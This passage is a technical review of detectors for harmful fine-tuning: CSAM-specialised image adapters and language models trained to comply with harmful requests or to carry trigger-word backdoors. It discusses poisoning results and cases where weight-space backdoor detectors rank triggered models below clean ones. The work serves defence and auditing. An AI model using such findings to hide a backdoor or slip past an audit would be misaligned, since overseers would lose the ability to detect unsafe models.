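The road picture left out everything an adapter might learn besides age. To add it to the model, take an adapter trained on children and give it a third output direction, at right angles to both w_A and w_C, with the same cue and k times the strength of the child direction. This stands for any other content. The child component of u₁ is then

1/√(1 + k²),

which is 1 with no other content, 0.71 at k = 1 and 0.32 at k = 3.

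To see how this affects a decision, suppose the detector turns components into probabilities as logistic regression usually does. It multiplies the child, youth and adult components by a constant, here 4, raises e to each result, and divides each exponential by their sum.

| What the adapter learned | Child component | Adult component | Child probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children only | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
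| Children, with other content equally strong | 0.71 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Children, with other content three times as strong | 0.32 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Other content only | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Adults, with other content three times as strong | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Adults only | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

All the adapters trained on children still rank above all the others, so the AUROC is 1. But at a threshold of 0.7, the detector would miss the child-trained adapter in the third row, and someone who looked only at confident labels would group it with the adapters trained on woodpeckers.

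Even the ranking becomes less reliable when scores vary between adapters. Suppose the child-minus-adult score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. Adapters trained only on children then outrank adapters trained only on other content 99% of the time. This falls to 95% at k = 1 and 77% at k = 3. The result would be worse if the other content had its own cue at right angles to the child cue, because the child direction would disappear from u₁ for any k above 1.

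Including more than one output direction per layer would help with that last problem. Africa and colleagues tried the three strongest directions on their seven-category task, and the AUROC rose only from 0.979 to 0.985. They took this to mean that one direction captures almost all of the signal. But each adapter had learned a single concept, so the other directions had little signal to capture. The comparison would be more informative on adapters that had learned several concepts, and they acknowledge that adapters outside the laboratory may vary more in how many they contain.

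Research on language models gives another reason to expect dilution. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow subjects and could identify the subject from the change in the models' activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this trace. The result is only a parallel, because activations on unrelated text differ from u₁, but it suggests that detectors developed on single-concept adapters may be working under unusually favourable conditions.

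### When two properties appear in the same picture

Adding a third direction treats CSAM as the sum of ordinary pictures of children and something else, which may be wrong. In the mixture test, each picture in the adapter's training set showed either an adult or a child. In CSAM, both properties belong to the same picture, and training on such pictures won't necessarily produce the sum of the two separate updates.

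*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes how adding the weight changes from two models fine-tuned on separate tasks often produces a model that is better at both. This tendency comes from the model's original training and isn't mathematically guaranteed. Doing two tasks is also different from combining them, and the result doesn't provide a formula for the update an adapter would learn from pictures with both properties.

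The base model also matters, because training changes a model mostly where its output differs from the training pictures. Suppose someone trains an adapter on pictures of children wearing an unusual hat. The base model can already draw children, so most of the update may concern the hat. The child component could then be far smaller than the children's prominence in the pictures suggests, and it might not lie along the direction that the detector learned from close-up faces. In the model above, the child component stays positive even when k is large, but for a real conjunction it could be zero or negative.

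The mixture test leaves this gap open. A harmless combination of attributes would probe it better than a mix of adults and children in any proportion. For example, a researcher could train the detector on plain faces and then score adapters trained on children and adults in the same unusual hats.

### A small share of faces

Africa and colleagues also mixed faces with other subjects in the training sets, using 90 adapters in all. This comes closer to the problem of detecting a target among other content. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the training pictures, u₁ distinguished the mixed adapters from unmixed ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. The AUROC reached 1.00 by the time faces made up half of the pictures.

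This is more encouraging than the worked model would suggest. In that model, with a shared cue, the face component of u₁ would be only 0.11 when faces make up 10% of the pictures, and 0.05 when they make up 5%. Either a simple classifier can detect a component that small, or the adapters learned more from the minority pictures than their share implies, as Li and colleagues' language models did with code.

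The test was about faces, though, not age. The paper describes the task as separating mixed adapters from unmixed ones, which suggests that the classifier was trained on both kinds and was not the age detector reused on a new task. At an AUROC of 0.80, a random unmixed adapter outscores a random mixed one a fifth of the time, which would produce many false alarms on a large platform.

The choice of negatives also made the task easier, because the unmixed adapters had no faces in their training data. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) reports a similar effect in a related problem, deciding whether a combination of two, four or seven adapters includes a particular known adapter. Scores computed from the weights perfectly separated combinations with the known adapter from those without it. The researchers then made the negatives harder by replacing the known adapter with another trained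 for the same task on the same base model. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives on these negatives, the best score detected only about half of the combinations with the known adapter. The corresponding hard case for a child-safety detector is an adapter trained on data with a small share of adult faces, which the face test did not include.

### Age learned behind a trigger

The other companion test used adapters whose main subject appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters that learned apparent age only with a trigger, and 60 matching adapters that learned it without one. u₁ identified the age group with an AUROC of 1.00 among the adapters without a trigger. Among those with a trigger, the average AUROC was 0.83, with 0.96 for child and 0.68 for youth, which implies about 0.85 for adult.

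The chance level for these figures is 0.5, not the "chance floor" of 0.33 that the paper uses. One third is the accuracy of random guessing among three equally common classes. The AUROC averages comparisons of one class against the rest, and each comparison has a chance level of 0.5 however many classes there are. *Multiclass Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC)*, in the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, marks chance at 0.5 in a three-class example. Africa and colleagues' own shuffled-label control scored 0.50 with seven categories, not one seventh.

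The correction hardly affects the child result, since 0.96 is high by any standard, but it makes the result for youth, the class that contains the legal age line, look much weaker. A score of 0.68 is about a third of the way from chance to perfect, rather than about halfway, as the paper's baseline implies. The sample was also small. If the 60 adapters were divided equally, each age group had 20, and the 95% margin of error on the youth score would be about ±0.15, which would put the lower end barely above chance.

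The classifier's training data matters more for transfer. Africa and colleagues measured the 0.83 within the group of adapters with triggers, so the classifier could learn from other trigger adapters labelled by age. They also found that u₁ separated the trigger adapters from the open ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The two kinds evidently differ in a consistent way, and a detector trained only on open adapters might do considerably worse than 0.83 on trigger adapters.

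## Fine-tuned language models with known shares of harmful training data

Researchers who study harmful text can often train a detector on the harm itself, because public datasets contain harmful requests and answers that comply with them. Bao and colleagues could therefore fine-tune language models on the behaviour they wanted to detect, while Africa and colleagues had only a proxy. Bao and colleagues' detector, TRACE, passed a larger and better controlled mixture test than the one with adults and children, but failed on a second kind of harmful behaviour.

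### A score between two averages

TRACE compares a fine-tuned model with the original model. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight change, a long list of numbers.

To interpret that list, Bao and colleagues first fine-tuned three groups of reference models. One group learned only to comply with harmful requests, another only to refuse them, and the third only benign tasks such as chat, mathematics and programming. The average weight change is μ_C for the compliance group, μ_S for the refusal group and μ_B for the benign group. The non-harmful reference is the midpoint of the refusal and benign averages, μ_N = (μ_S + μ_B)/2.

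For an unknown model with weight change x, TRACE finds the two coefficients, neither of them negative, that bring γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N as close as possible to x. The score is the harmful coefficient's share of the total:

s_H = γ_C/(γ_C + γ_N + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model had only three weights, with μ_C = (4, 1, 0), μ_S = (0, 4, 0) and μ_B = (2, 2, 0). Then μ_N is (1, 3, 0). An unknown model with the weight change (6, 7, 0) equals μ_C + 2μ_N, so its score is 1/3. Doubling the change doubles both coefficients, so the score stays the same.

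If the change is instead (6, 7, 20), the best coefficients are still 1 and 2 and the score is still 1/3, because both references have a zero in the third position. A change of (0, 0, 20) scores 0, the same as a model that learned only harmless tasks. You can't tell from the score alone whether a model has changed in a direction the references don't cover.

### The 760 mixtures

The main test used one 7- or 8-billion-parameter model from each of the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. Bao and colleagues chose 19 proportions of harmful compliance between 0% and 100%, filled the rest of each training set with benign tasks, and trained each model ten times per proportion. This produced 190 fine-tuned models per family and 760 in all. The Spearman correlation between the harmful proportion and the score was 0.988 for Llama, 0.986 for Mistral, 0.987 for Qwen and 0.992 for OLMo.

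Like the mixtures of adult and child pictures, these mixtures lie between the detector's references. But here the far end of the range is the harmful behaviour itself, so the rising score is direct evidence about the target.

TRACE was also sensitive to small shares. Its AUROC for telling mixed models from entirely benign ones was 0.718 when 1% of the training examples were harmful, 0.843 at 2% and 0.995 at 5%. Each training set had 100 examples, so 1% means a single harmful example, which the model saw about 16 times.

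The score isn't an estimate of the percentage of harmful data, however. On a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it averaged 0.103 when none of the training data was harmful and 0.849 when all of it was. On the 32-billion-parameter version, the averages were 0.150 and 0.924. Anyone using TRACE to make decisions would have to set a threshold for each base model.

### Ruling out other explanations

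Raising the share of harmful compliance in the training data also raises the share of harmful requests. A detector could therefore measure the share of harmful compliance perfectly by responding only to dangerous subject matter, but it would then also flag developers who had trained their models to refuse harmful requests.

Bao and colleagues checked for this with matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair trained on the same harmful requests and benign examples, in the same order and with the same random seed, but one learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. As the share of harmful requests grew, the score rose for the compliant models, while for the refusing ones it stayed much lower and generally fell. The score separated the two kinds of model with an AUROC of 0.988. The adult-child test had no such control, so any other difference between the two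 sets of pictures varied along with age.

All the refusals in the matched pairs came from eight fixed texts that the refusal references were also trained on, so part of the separation may come from those particular texts. Refusals worded differently would be a harder test.

Answer length is another possible confound. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) retrained misbehaving language models on good answers, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length. Length explains TRACE's results much less well. Average answer length separated models whose training data was 5% harmful from benign models with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 for TRACE.

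A mixture test also has to separate the effect of the proportion of harmful examples from the effect of their number, because the two rise together in training sets of a fixed size. Bao and colleagues therefore used sets of 50, 100 and 200 examples, so that 20 harmful examples make up 40% of the smallest set and 10% of the largest. For a given number of harmful examples, a higher proportion always gave a higher score. Quadrupling the size of the set while keeping the proportion constant moved the score by less than 0.02 on average. The proportion alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in scores, compared with 61% to 76% for the number alone.

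This control rules out the number of distinct examples as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the proportion of harmful data from the total amount of harmful training. Every run had 100 steps of 16 examples, so a model with 40% harmful data trained on harmful examples about 640 times in total, whether its training set contained 20 different ones or 80. In other runs the researchers halved or doubled the number of steps, and the scores kept their order, although their level could shift.

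The distinction matters in practice because some harmful behaviours depend on the number of harmful examples rather than their proportion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents could teach models of different sizes to respond badly to a trigger phrase, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A score that follows the proportion could therefore be close to its level for a harmless model even if the model had fully learned such a behaviour.

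### Other datasets and measured behaviour

The harmful examples came from two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Bao and colleagues built the harmful and refusal references from one dataset and scored models trained on the other. The eight correlations between the proportion of harmful training data and the score ranged from 0.791 to 0.970, and seven were about 0.94 or higher. TRACE also separated compliant from refusing models perfectly.

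The two datasets are closely related, though. The same Peking University group made both, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes its dataset as a "sibling project" of the one in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). A stricter test used a new collection of 98 harmful examples and new code and mathematics problems, with no prompts that had appeared in the reference data. The correlations were between 0.983 and 0.990, which is good evidence that TRACE can recognise harmful compliance learned from an unfamiliar source.

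Bao and colleagues also tested dilution with ordinary text, the weak point in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on 10,000 examples from 13 ordinary sources, replacing at most 10% of the examples with harmful ones. The correlations were 0.979 and 0.992 with the references unchanged.

All of these results compare a score with the contents of a training set, but a model's behaviour may follow those contents quite differently from the score. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with known shares of insecure code or bad health advice. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still showed no misaligned behaviour on their tests. Misaligned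 behaviour appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code. Such an early signal is useful to auditors, but they still need to compare a score that follows the training data separately with the model's behaviour.

Bao and colleagues made that comparison on 300 models at different stages of training. They tried to get harmful answers with four automated attacks, and a separate classifier judged whether each attack succeeded. The correlation between TRACE's score and the attack success rate was 0.931 for Llama, 0.887 for Qwen, 0.854 for OLMo and 0.716 for Mistral.

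Much of this association reflects differences between the three groups of models. Models trained to comply have higher scores and are easier to attack. After the researchers adjusted for the type and stage of training, the correlations fell to 0.52 for Llama, 0.31 for Qwen and 0.30 for OLMo, and Mistral's was −0.18. TRACE is therefore much better at identifying what kind of training a model received than at predicting which of two similarly trained models is more dangerous.

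### A toxic behaviour behind a trigger

The test most relevant to proxies used a different harm. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on a public dataset in which instructions containing a trigger word have toxic answers and all others have normal ones. When half the examples contained the trigger, the models gave toxic answers to at least 99.7% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see almost nothing wrong, so reading the weights could be especially valuable here.

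The researchers then scored models trained on data with 1% to 50% triggered examples against clean models, first using the original references and then after adding a reference made from models with the triggered behaviour.

| Model family | AUROC with original references | AUROC with triggered reference added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.260 | 0.719 |
| Mistral | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| Qwen | 0.146 | 0.990 |
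| OLMo | 0.135 | 0.563 |
| Average | 0.232 | 0.721 |

An average of 0.232 is well below chance, so a platform that reviewed the highest scores first would tend to start with the clean models. Reversing the score would give 0.768 on this test, but it would also reverse the ranking for harmful compliance. Nobody would know to reverse the score without some triggered models to test.

The exact figures are uncertain because there were at most five clean models per family. The trigger hardly worked in models with 1% triggered examples, so some of the positives had barely learned the behaviour. That would make them hard to tell from clean models and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but it wouldn't explain an AUROC this far below 0.5.

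The three-weight example suggests how the failure could happen. If learning the trigger changes the weights mainly in directions that the references don't cover, the score depends on the small remaining overlap, which may resemble harmless training more than harmful compliance. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to references that don't represent this kind of change, but they don't establish why the ranking reversed.

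This result weakens the case for assuming that a detector with a smooth gradient will work on a related harm. TRACE ranked the models with a new harmful behaviour the wrong way round, even though it had a higher correlation than the age detector (at least 0.986, against 0.94), had passed stricter controls, and had real harmful behaviour among its references.

TRACE's failure doesn't show that the age detector would fail on CSAM adapters. TRACE summarises weights differently and learned from harmful examples, so its results don't measure how well training on a harmless proxy works. The two properties are also related differently, since CSAM always involves a child, but a toxic answer to a trigger word need not involve compliance with a harmful request.

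Two other weight-space detectors have failed in a similar way. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained a classifier on language-model adapters that had learned to prefer bad answers. Its AUROC was 1.00 on adapters made by the same training method and 0.00 on adapters whose weights Paul had calculated without training. The calculated adapters could no longer produce coherent text, so they are a poor stand-in for realistic harmful ones. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a classifier to detect triggered behaviours in ordinary LoRA adapters. Its AUROC was 1.000 on three variants of LoRA and 0.000 on a fourth, which adjusts the adapter's rank during training.

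Triggered behaviour leaves a detectable trace. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on adapters made with the same toxic-trigger dataset and reached an AUROC of 1.000, and *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation of poisoned and benign adapters. Bao and colleagues got only 0.565 with their own adaptation of the *PEFTGuard* classifier. This may be partly because they shrank its input by pooling neighbouring weights, since Sun and colleagues saw a large drop in performance when they replaced their detector's first layer with average pooling.

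Training on more varied harmful examples helped Sun and colleagues' classifiers handle unfamiliar triggers. Classifiers trained on one type of trigger were often close to 50% accurate on another. Those trained on three types with a modified procedure were between 90% and 95% accurate on the fourth.

Inspection without such examples has worked less well so far. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a leading language model examined other models' weights. It flagged 2 of 17 models with hidden behaviours and none of 21 clean ones. It often found the changed output but didn't report a backdoor unless it also found the trigger.

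TRACE needed more reference models for the triggered behaviour than for ordinary harmful compliance, where four to eight per group had worked almost as well as sixteen. For the triggered behaviour, the average AUROC was about 0.28 with one or two triggered reference models, 0.35 with eight and 0.72 with all 24. Adding triggered models also lowered the AUROC on the original task from 0.911 to 0.875. A developer who cannot lawfully make models with the target behaviour could not build these reference models.

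## Tests on real abuse-specialised adapters

In April 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues from MIT, Boston University and Thorn published tests of a detector on 126 real CSAM adapters held by authorised bodies. They found that a detector can learn to recognise these adapters, which tests on harmless adapters could not have shown. But they trained their detector on CSAM adapters, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether training on harmless proxies transfers to harmful targets.

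### Gaussian probing

The image models in these tests start from random noise and remove it over many steps, and a decoder then turns the result into a picture. Gaussian probing, the team's method, uses the noise-removing part of the model and leaves out the decoder:

1. Load the adapter into its base model and supply random noise, with no text prompt.
2. Record the activations at a few chosen layers at each of 30 noise-removal steps.
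3. Repeat with fresh noise, up to 1,024 times, and average everything recorded.
4. Give the average to a linear classifier.

Let H(Δ; ν) be the activations for adapter Δ and noise sample ν, averaged over the steps. With m noise samples, the summary of the adapter is

Ψ(Δ) = [H(Δ; ν₁) + … + H(Δ; νₘ)]/m.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and an adapter is run for two steps on each of two noise samples. The first sample gives (1, 2) and then (3, 2), and the second gives (1, 4) and then (3, 8), so the average over all four is (2, 4). If another adapter raises the second activation by 1 throughout, its average is (2, 5), and a classifier can use the second number to tell the two adapters apart. Every adapter receives the same noise samples, so the difference can't come from the noise.

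Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that this average converges as the number of noise samples grows, and that a suitable classifier will then be correct, provided the classes are a clear distance apart. Only an experiment can show whether they are. The proof also does not cover a class that is missing from the training data, as the harmful class is for every proxy-trained detector.

The team could not rely on an earlier technique for auditing models without generating images, because it needed a few pictures of the target concept, which nobody outside the authorised bodies could lawfully supply. The team also chose not to optimise the noise for detection, although that might have improved the scores, because optimised inputs could lead a model to generate abuse imagery and a court might infer intent from the attempt. Africa and colleagues, who rebuilt the method for their comparison, describe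 it as needing a full noise-removal run for each adapter. Such a run is closer to generating an image than reading a file of weights is, so an organisation would need legal advice before probing suspect adapters.

### Telling pornography from ordinary pictures

Before studying CSAM, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, with random training settings. They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that used compressed raw weights. Both methods were almost perfect in ordinary cross-validation. The researchers regard this result as an upper bound on real-world performance, because real-world adapters vary in many more ways.

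The adapters were trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, so about a quarter of them had a single training step and could hardly have changed the pictures their base model produced. The classifiers' almost perfect score means that they recognised many of these too, so they were detecting what an adapter had trained on rather than what it can generate. This may help a platform looking for adapters made from abuse images, but it makes the score a poor measure of how dangerous an adapter is.

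Adapters can change the network that forms the image, the text encoder that turns a prompt into numbers, or both. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using activations from both parts raised the AUROC by 0.067 over the better part alone and recall, the share of positives that the detector finds, by 0.282. This matters for the age-trained detector too, because it uses activations from only the image-forming network. Among the public adapters for which Africa and colleagues found detailed training records, about half changed the text encoder, though perhaps usually alongside the image-forming network.

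On two base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the raw weights did better with left-out datasets but also separated datasets of the same kind. Gaussian probing behaved more as a pornography detector should there. It scored near 0.5 on pairs of ordinary datasets and pairs of adult ones, and high on pairs with one of each.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the raw weights did better because of accidental features of the datasets, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Their pairwise test shows that the weights contain information about the dataset, but a classifier trained to find pornography need not use that information. One that relied on it heavily should have done worse on datasets it had never seen, yet the raw-weight classifier did better. Gaussian probing did pick up some dataset identity on SDXL, the model on which it did better in the test with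 left-out datasets. A method that keeps more information about the pictures, including information that carries over to new sources, may simply be more sensitive to the dataset too.

Gaussian probing can also detect differences unrelated to sexual content. It scored 0.986 on Africa and colleagues' seven harmless categories, each from its own dataset. Pornography differs from ordinary picture collections in non-sexual ways too, such as how often a human body fills the frame. A comparison with lawful, non-sexual pictures of people at similar distances would show how much detection depends on sexual content.

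For proxy supervision, the test on held-out datasets is the encouraging part of this work. A detector trained on adapters made from some pornography datasets can recognise adapters made from others. But the test doesn't cover transfer to a different property, and the same team made all the adapters with the same software and range of settings.

### Update size as a shortcut

People who make similar adapters tend to copy each other's training settings, so the settings of public adapters aren't random. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected 1,118 SDXL adapters from CivitAI to see what difference this makes, though the split they give, 493 ordinary and 525 adult, adds up to 100 fewer. They sorted the adapters using metadata, user reports and an automatic check of the sample pictures, so some labels are probably wrong.

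The adult adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the ordinary ones, and a median learning rate of 0.0002, compared with 0.0001. Higher ranks and learning rates both tend to produce larger updates, which helps explain why update sizes alone had worked about as well as the raw weights. The size of a layer's update here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

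The team then set the size of every layer's update to 1 in the test adapters, leaving the training adapters as they were.

| Method | AUROC, original sizes | AUROC, sizes equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The false-positive rate of the raw-weight classifier also rose by 20%. Gaussian probing held up, and its small rise is probably noise.

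The drop for raw weights is less certain than the table suggests. The margin of error grew from ±0.012 to ±0.095, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93, a range that includes the original score. Equalising sizes also changes what an adapter does, because a layer's contribution to the output grows with the size of its update, so the test doesn't show that the altered adapters would still work as their makers intended.

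A platform could remove this shortcut by equalising the sizes before training and scoring. The u₁ method does so automatically, because it keeps only directions. However, size depends on the subject as well as the training recipe, since some subjects evidently require larger changes to the base model than others. When Africa and colleagues randomised their training settings, the sizes of 16 layers alone still gave an AUROC of 0.850 over their seven subject categories.

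The shortcut is a particular problem for detectors trained on adult-pornography adapters and meant to find CSAM adapters. Suppose the people who make CSAM adapters also favour high ranks and learning rates. A detector that had learned only to spot large updates would then rank their adapters above most ordinary ones, and its results on real CSAM adapters would look like successful transfer. The detector would stop working if those makers changed their settings, or if makers of ordinary adapters adopted the same ones. A test on real CSAM adapters therefore needs to include a size-only classifier for comparison.

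### Results on CSAM adapters

In the main test, the classifier labelled each adapter as ordinary, adult or CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues took about 1,000 adapters from CivitAI for the ordinary and adult classes. They never possessed the CSAM adapters and do not disclose how the authorised bodies obtained or verified them. The figures below are for Gaussian probing, averaged over five-fold cross-validation.

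| Base model | CSAM adapters | Noise samples | CSAM adapters detected | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM | Adult adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | All | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | All | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | All | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The paper's error chart caption and main text seem to disagree about whether adult or ordinary adapters have the higher false-positive rate. The caption gives 2–4% for adult adapters and under 1% for ordinary ones. The main text gives the highest rate as 4.21%, for ordinary FLUX.1-dev adapters, and gives 1.90% for adult ones.

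The two accounts are consistent if the order differs between base models, as it does in the table. This reading is supported by the caption, whose figure of under 1% covers only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The 1.90% figure also rounds to the bottom of the range for adult adapters. Alternatively, the two FLUX.1-dev figures may have been mixed up.

The difference matters because Suriyakumar and colleagues treat the two kinds of error differently. Some adapters sold or shared as adult material may have been trained on abuse images, so a flag counted as an error could be a correct detection. The researchers suggest inspecting these cases further, but accept that flags on ordinary adapters are most likely real errors. If 4.21% is right for ordinary adapters, most of the detector's likely real errors are on FLUX, the family that accounts for more than two-thirds of the adapters in Africa and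 colleagues' survey.

The higher error rate on FLUX.1-dev may come from using only four noise samples. The team used so few because the model is large and security restrictions limited how they could handle the CSAM adapters. An average of four samples normally has about 11 times the random error of an average of 512. Using the same four for every adapter removes much of that error from the comparisons, but four samples may still miss responses that a larger set would reveal.

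The raw weights did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 for separating CSAM adapters from the other classes. The team attributes this to the small number of CSAM adapters. Its compressed weights had 256 numbers for every layer, too many for a classifier to learn from reliably with only 18 positive examples. This shortage is an argument for proxies, because a laboratory can train as many harmless adapters as its budget allows, whereas the supply of real CSAM adapters for training depends on what authorised bodies have found and are willing to use.

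### Separable classes and other differences between them

The training data included CSAM adapters, so the results show that the three classes are separable when a developer has examples of all of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe their results as evidence of separability in the data they had, and do not claim near-perfect detection in use.

Even the narrower conclusion is uncertain, and not only because the samples are small. The ordinary and adult adapters came from CivitAI, while the origin of the CSAM adapters is secret. If the CSAM adapters came from a few makers, they might share training software, settings or a modified base model, and a classifier could recognise them by those features. Several might also be successive versions of one adapter. Random splitting would then put near-copies in both the training and test sets, making the ones in the test set easy to detect.

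The team's test with left-out datasets addressed this problem for pornography, but there is no equivalent for CSAM. An equivalent test would train the classifier on some makers' adapters and test it on another maker's. An authorised body might be able to do this without revealing where the adapters came from, by grouping the files by origin and releasing only the scores.

A smaller concern is that activations vary slightly with the machine that computes them. The team argues that this is harmless because the variation is unrelated to class, but that holds only if adapters of all three classes ran on the same kinds of machine. The CSAM adapters stayed with the authorised bodies, and it is unclear from the published description where the others ran. The team checked that classifiers couldn't distinguish averages made from different noise samples, but this didn't test for differences between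 machines. Probing a few dozen ordinary adapters on the authorised bodies' equipment would show whether the hardware affects classification.

The result is still impressive. Gaussian probing separated CSAM adapters from both adult-pornography adapters and adapters for ordinary pictures. Adult pornography is the harder comparison and the one a platform most needs. A detector that responded only to sexual content could not have distinguished CSAM adapters from adult-pornography adapters.

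### The missing experiment

Neither the main text nor the appendices report a detector trained only on ordinary and adult adapters and then scored on CSAM adapters. This experiment would have tested proxy supervision directly and taken little extra work, because the team already had activations from all three classes and needed only to leave the CSAM adapters out of training.

If CSAM adapters scored as high as adult ones, the detector's training on adult content would have transferred to the harmful target. A platform that bans all sexual adapters could then use the detector immediately, but one that allows adult material would still have to separate the two. If CSAM adapters scored between the adult and ordinary adapters, or close to the ordinary ones, a detector trained on pornography would miss many of them. That would cast doubt on the common assumption that adult material is a reasonable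 proxy.

The age-trained detector could also be tested on the same adapters. Africa and colleagues have versions of it for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and the authorised bodies have 52 adapters for those two models. Some of the 52 might lack the layers that the detector reads, since about a fifth of the public adapters in the survey changed no attention layers. Finding out how many lack them would also be useful.

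A developer with both detectors could then test them in combination. Classifiers trained on lawful material would score each adapter for sexual content and for apparent youth, and the platform would flag adapters that scored high on both. This might work even if neither detector was useful alone. It could also fail if training on pictures with both properties doesn't leave the same two traces as training on each property separately. The hardest negatives would be lawful adapters for sexual content showing youthful-looking adults. The 126 existing adapters could provide a first answer without the harmful files leaving the organisations that hold them.

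### A large harmless collection and a small explicit one

Duszenko and Bielak made 100,000 adapters on 264 harmless concepts, which they grouped into ten general classes such as dogs, cars and fruit. They also reported near-perfect detection of sexually explicit adapters, but for this they trained a new classifier on a separate set of 160 adapters instead of using the large collection. Both kinds of content were in the training data, as in the CSAM test, so they didn't test transfer.

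Only a design choice carried over from the harmless collection, the use of a single layer, which had worked better than using all layers when examples were scarce. Borrowing a design is a sensible use of harmless data because it requires only that explicit and ordinary adapters store information in similar places. Transferring a classifier also requires that the same directions separate the classes in both kinds of adapter.

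Duszenko and Bielak's classifier became much more accurate as their collection of harmless adapters grew. Using all the raw weights, its accuracy on the ten classes was 16% with 1,000 adapters, 66% with 10,000 and 93% with 50,000, compared with 10% for guessing. The whole collection of 100,000 took 2,096 GPU-hours, which is within reach of most companies that host models.

A good score on harmless data may come from a shortcut. With 50,000 adapters, a classifier that received only five statistics for each adapter (the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum of its weights) was as accurate as the one that received nearly 100,000 numbers. Five statistics can hardly describe a dog or a car, so they must reflect some broad side effect of training on each class. The training prompts also contained the class name, so the weights could differ because of the prompts as well as the pictures.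 On the small explicit set, similar statistics reached only 67%, so whatever made them effective on the ten classes did not help much there.

### Use since publication

Zewe (2026), in the July MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reported that the procedure identified CSAM adapters "with 100 percent accuracy". That figure is the recall, so it doesn't account for false positives. The classifier also flagged up to 4.21% of the adapters in a harmless class.

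In the same article, Suriyakumar describes the method as a way for platforms and law enforcement to test whether a model can generate CSAM. The experiments support only the narrower claim that it can recognise adapters specialised for generating CSAM. A general model may be able to combine childhood and sexual content without such an adapter, and the team lists detection in unmodified base models as future work.

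Independent work has so far confirmed only part of the method. Africa and colleagues' version of Gaussian probing recovered the subjects of harmless adapters well, but they had no CSAM adapters to test. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026), which appeared two months before the MIT and Thorn results, proposes combining several kinds of evidence, including a model's parameters and the path it takes while removing noise. It leaves controlled experiments to later work.

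Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote in April that organisations might begin using the method in partnership with Thorn, and they set up an address where researchers can report weaknesses privately. Zewe describes what a hosting platform could do with the method but names none that had adopted it. According to the article, the team next plans to test the method on a larger set of adapters.

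## Pornography classifiers and age estimators tested on abuse images

For more than a decade, researchers have flagged images that score high for both sexual content and apparent youth. They usually train one detector on adult pornography and another on ordinary faces, so training requires no abuse images. In several cases, police or a hotline then tested the detectors on real abuse images. The adapter detector trained on apparent age has not yet been tested this way.

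Companies use the method too. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes it as one of the industry's two main ways to find new abuse images, along with training on confirmed CSAM.

### The combination rule

Macedo Neto (2019), in *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces*, gives a clear version of the rule:

1. A classifier gives the image a score between 0 and 1 for sexual content. If the score is below 0.3, the image passes.
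2. Otherwise, a second program looks for faces.
3. An age network sorts each face into an age group. If at least one face is a child's, the system flags the image.

An image with no visible face therefore passes, whatever else it shows.

Yahoo trained the sexual-content classifier on a private image collection. Macedo Neto trained the age network on Adience, a public collection of everyday photographs of faces. The test set was 2,138 images that the Brazilian Federal Police had collected and labelled. Of these, 836 showed a child and contained nudity or sexual activity. The rest included adult pornography, ordinary pictures of people and 508 images with nobody in them.

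The age network distinguished children from adults with 94.1% accuracy on ordinary faces, while the child-detection step was 82.6% accurate on the police images. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is measured per face and the second per image, including images where the program failed to find the face. The child-detection step still missed more than a quarter of the police images in which a child's face was visible.

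### Why the accuracies don't multiply

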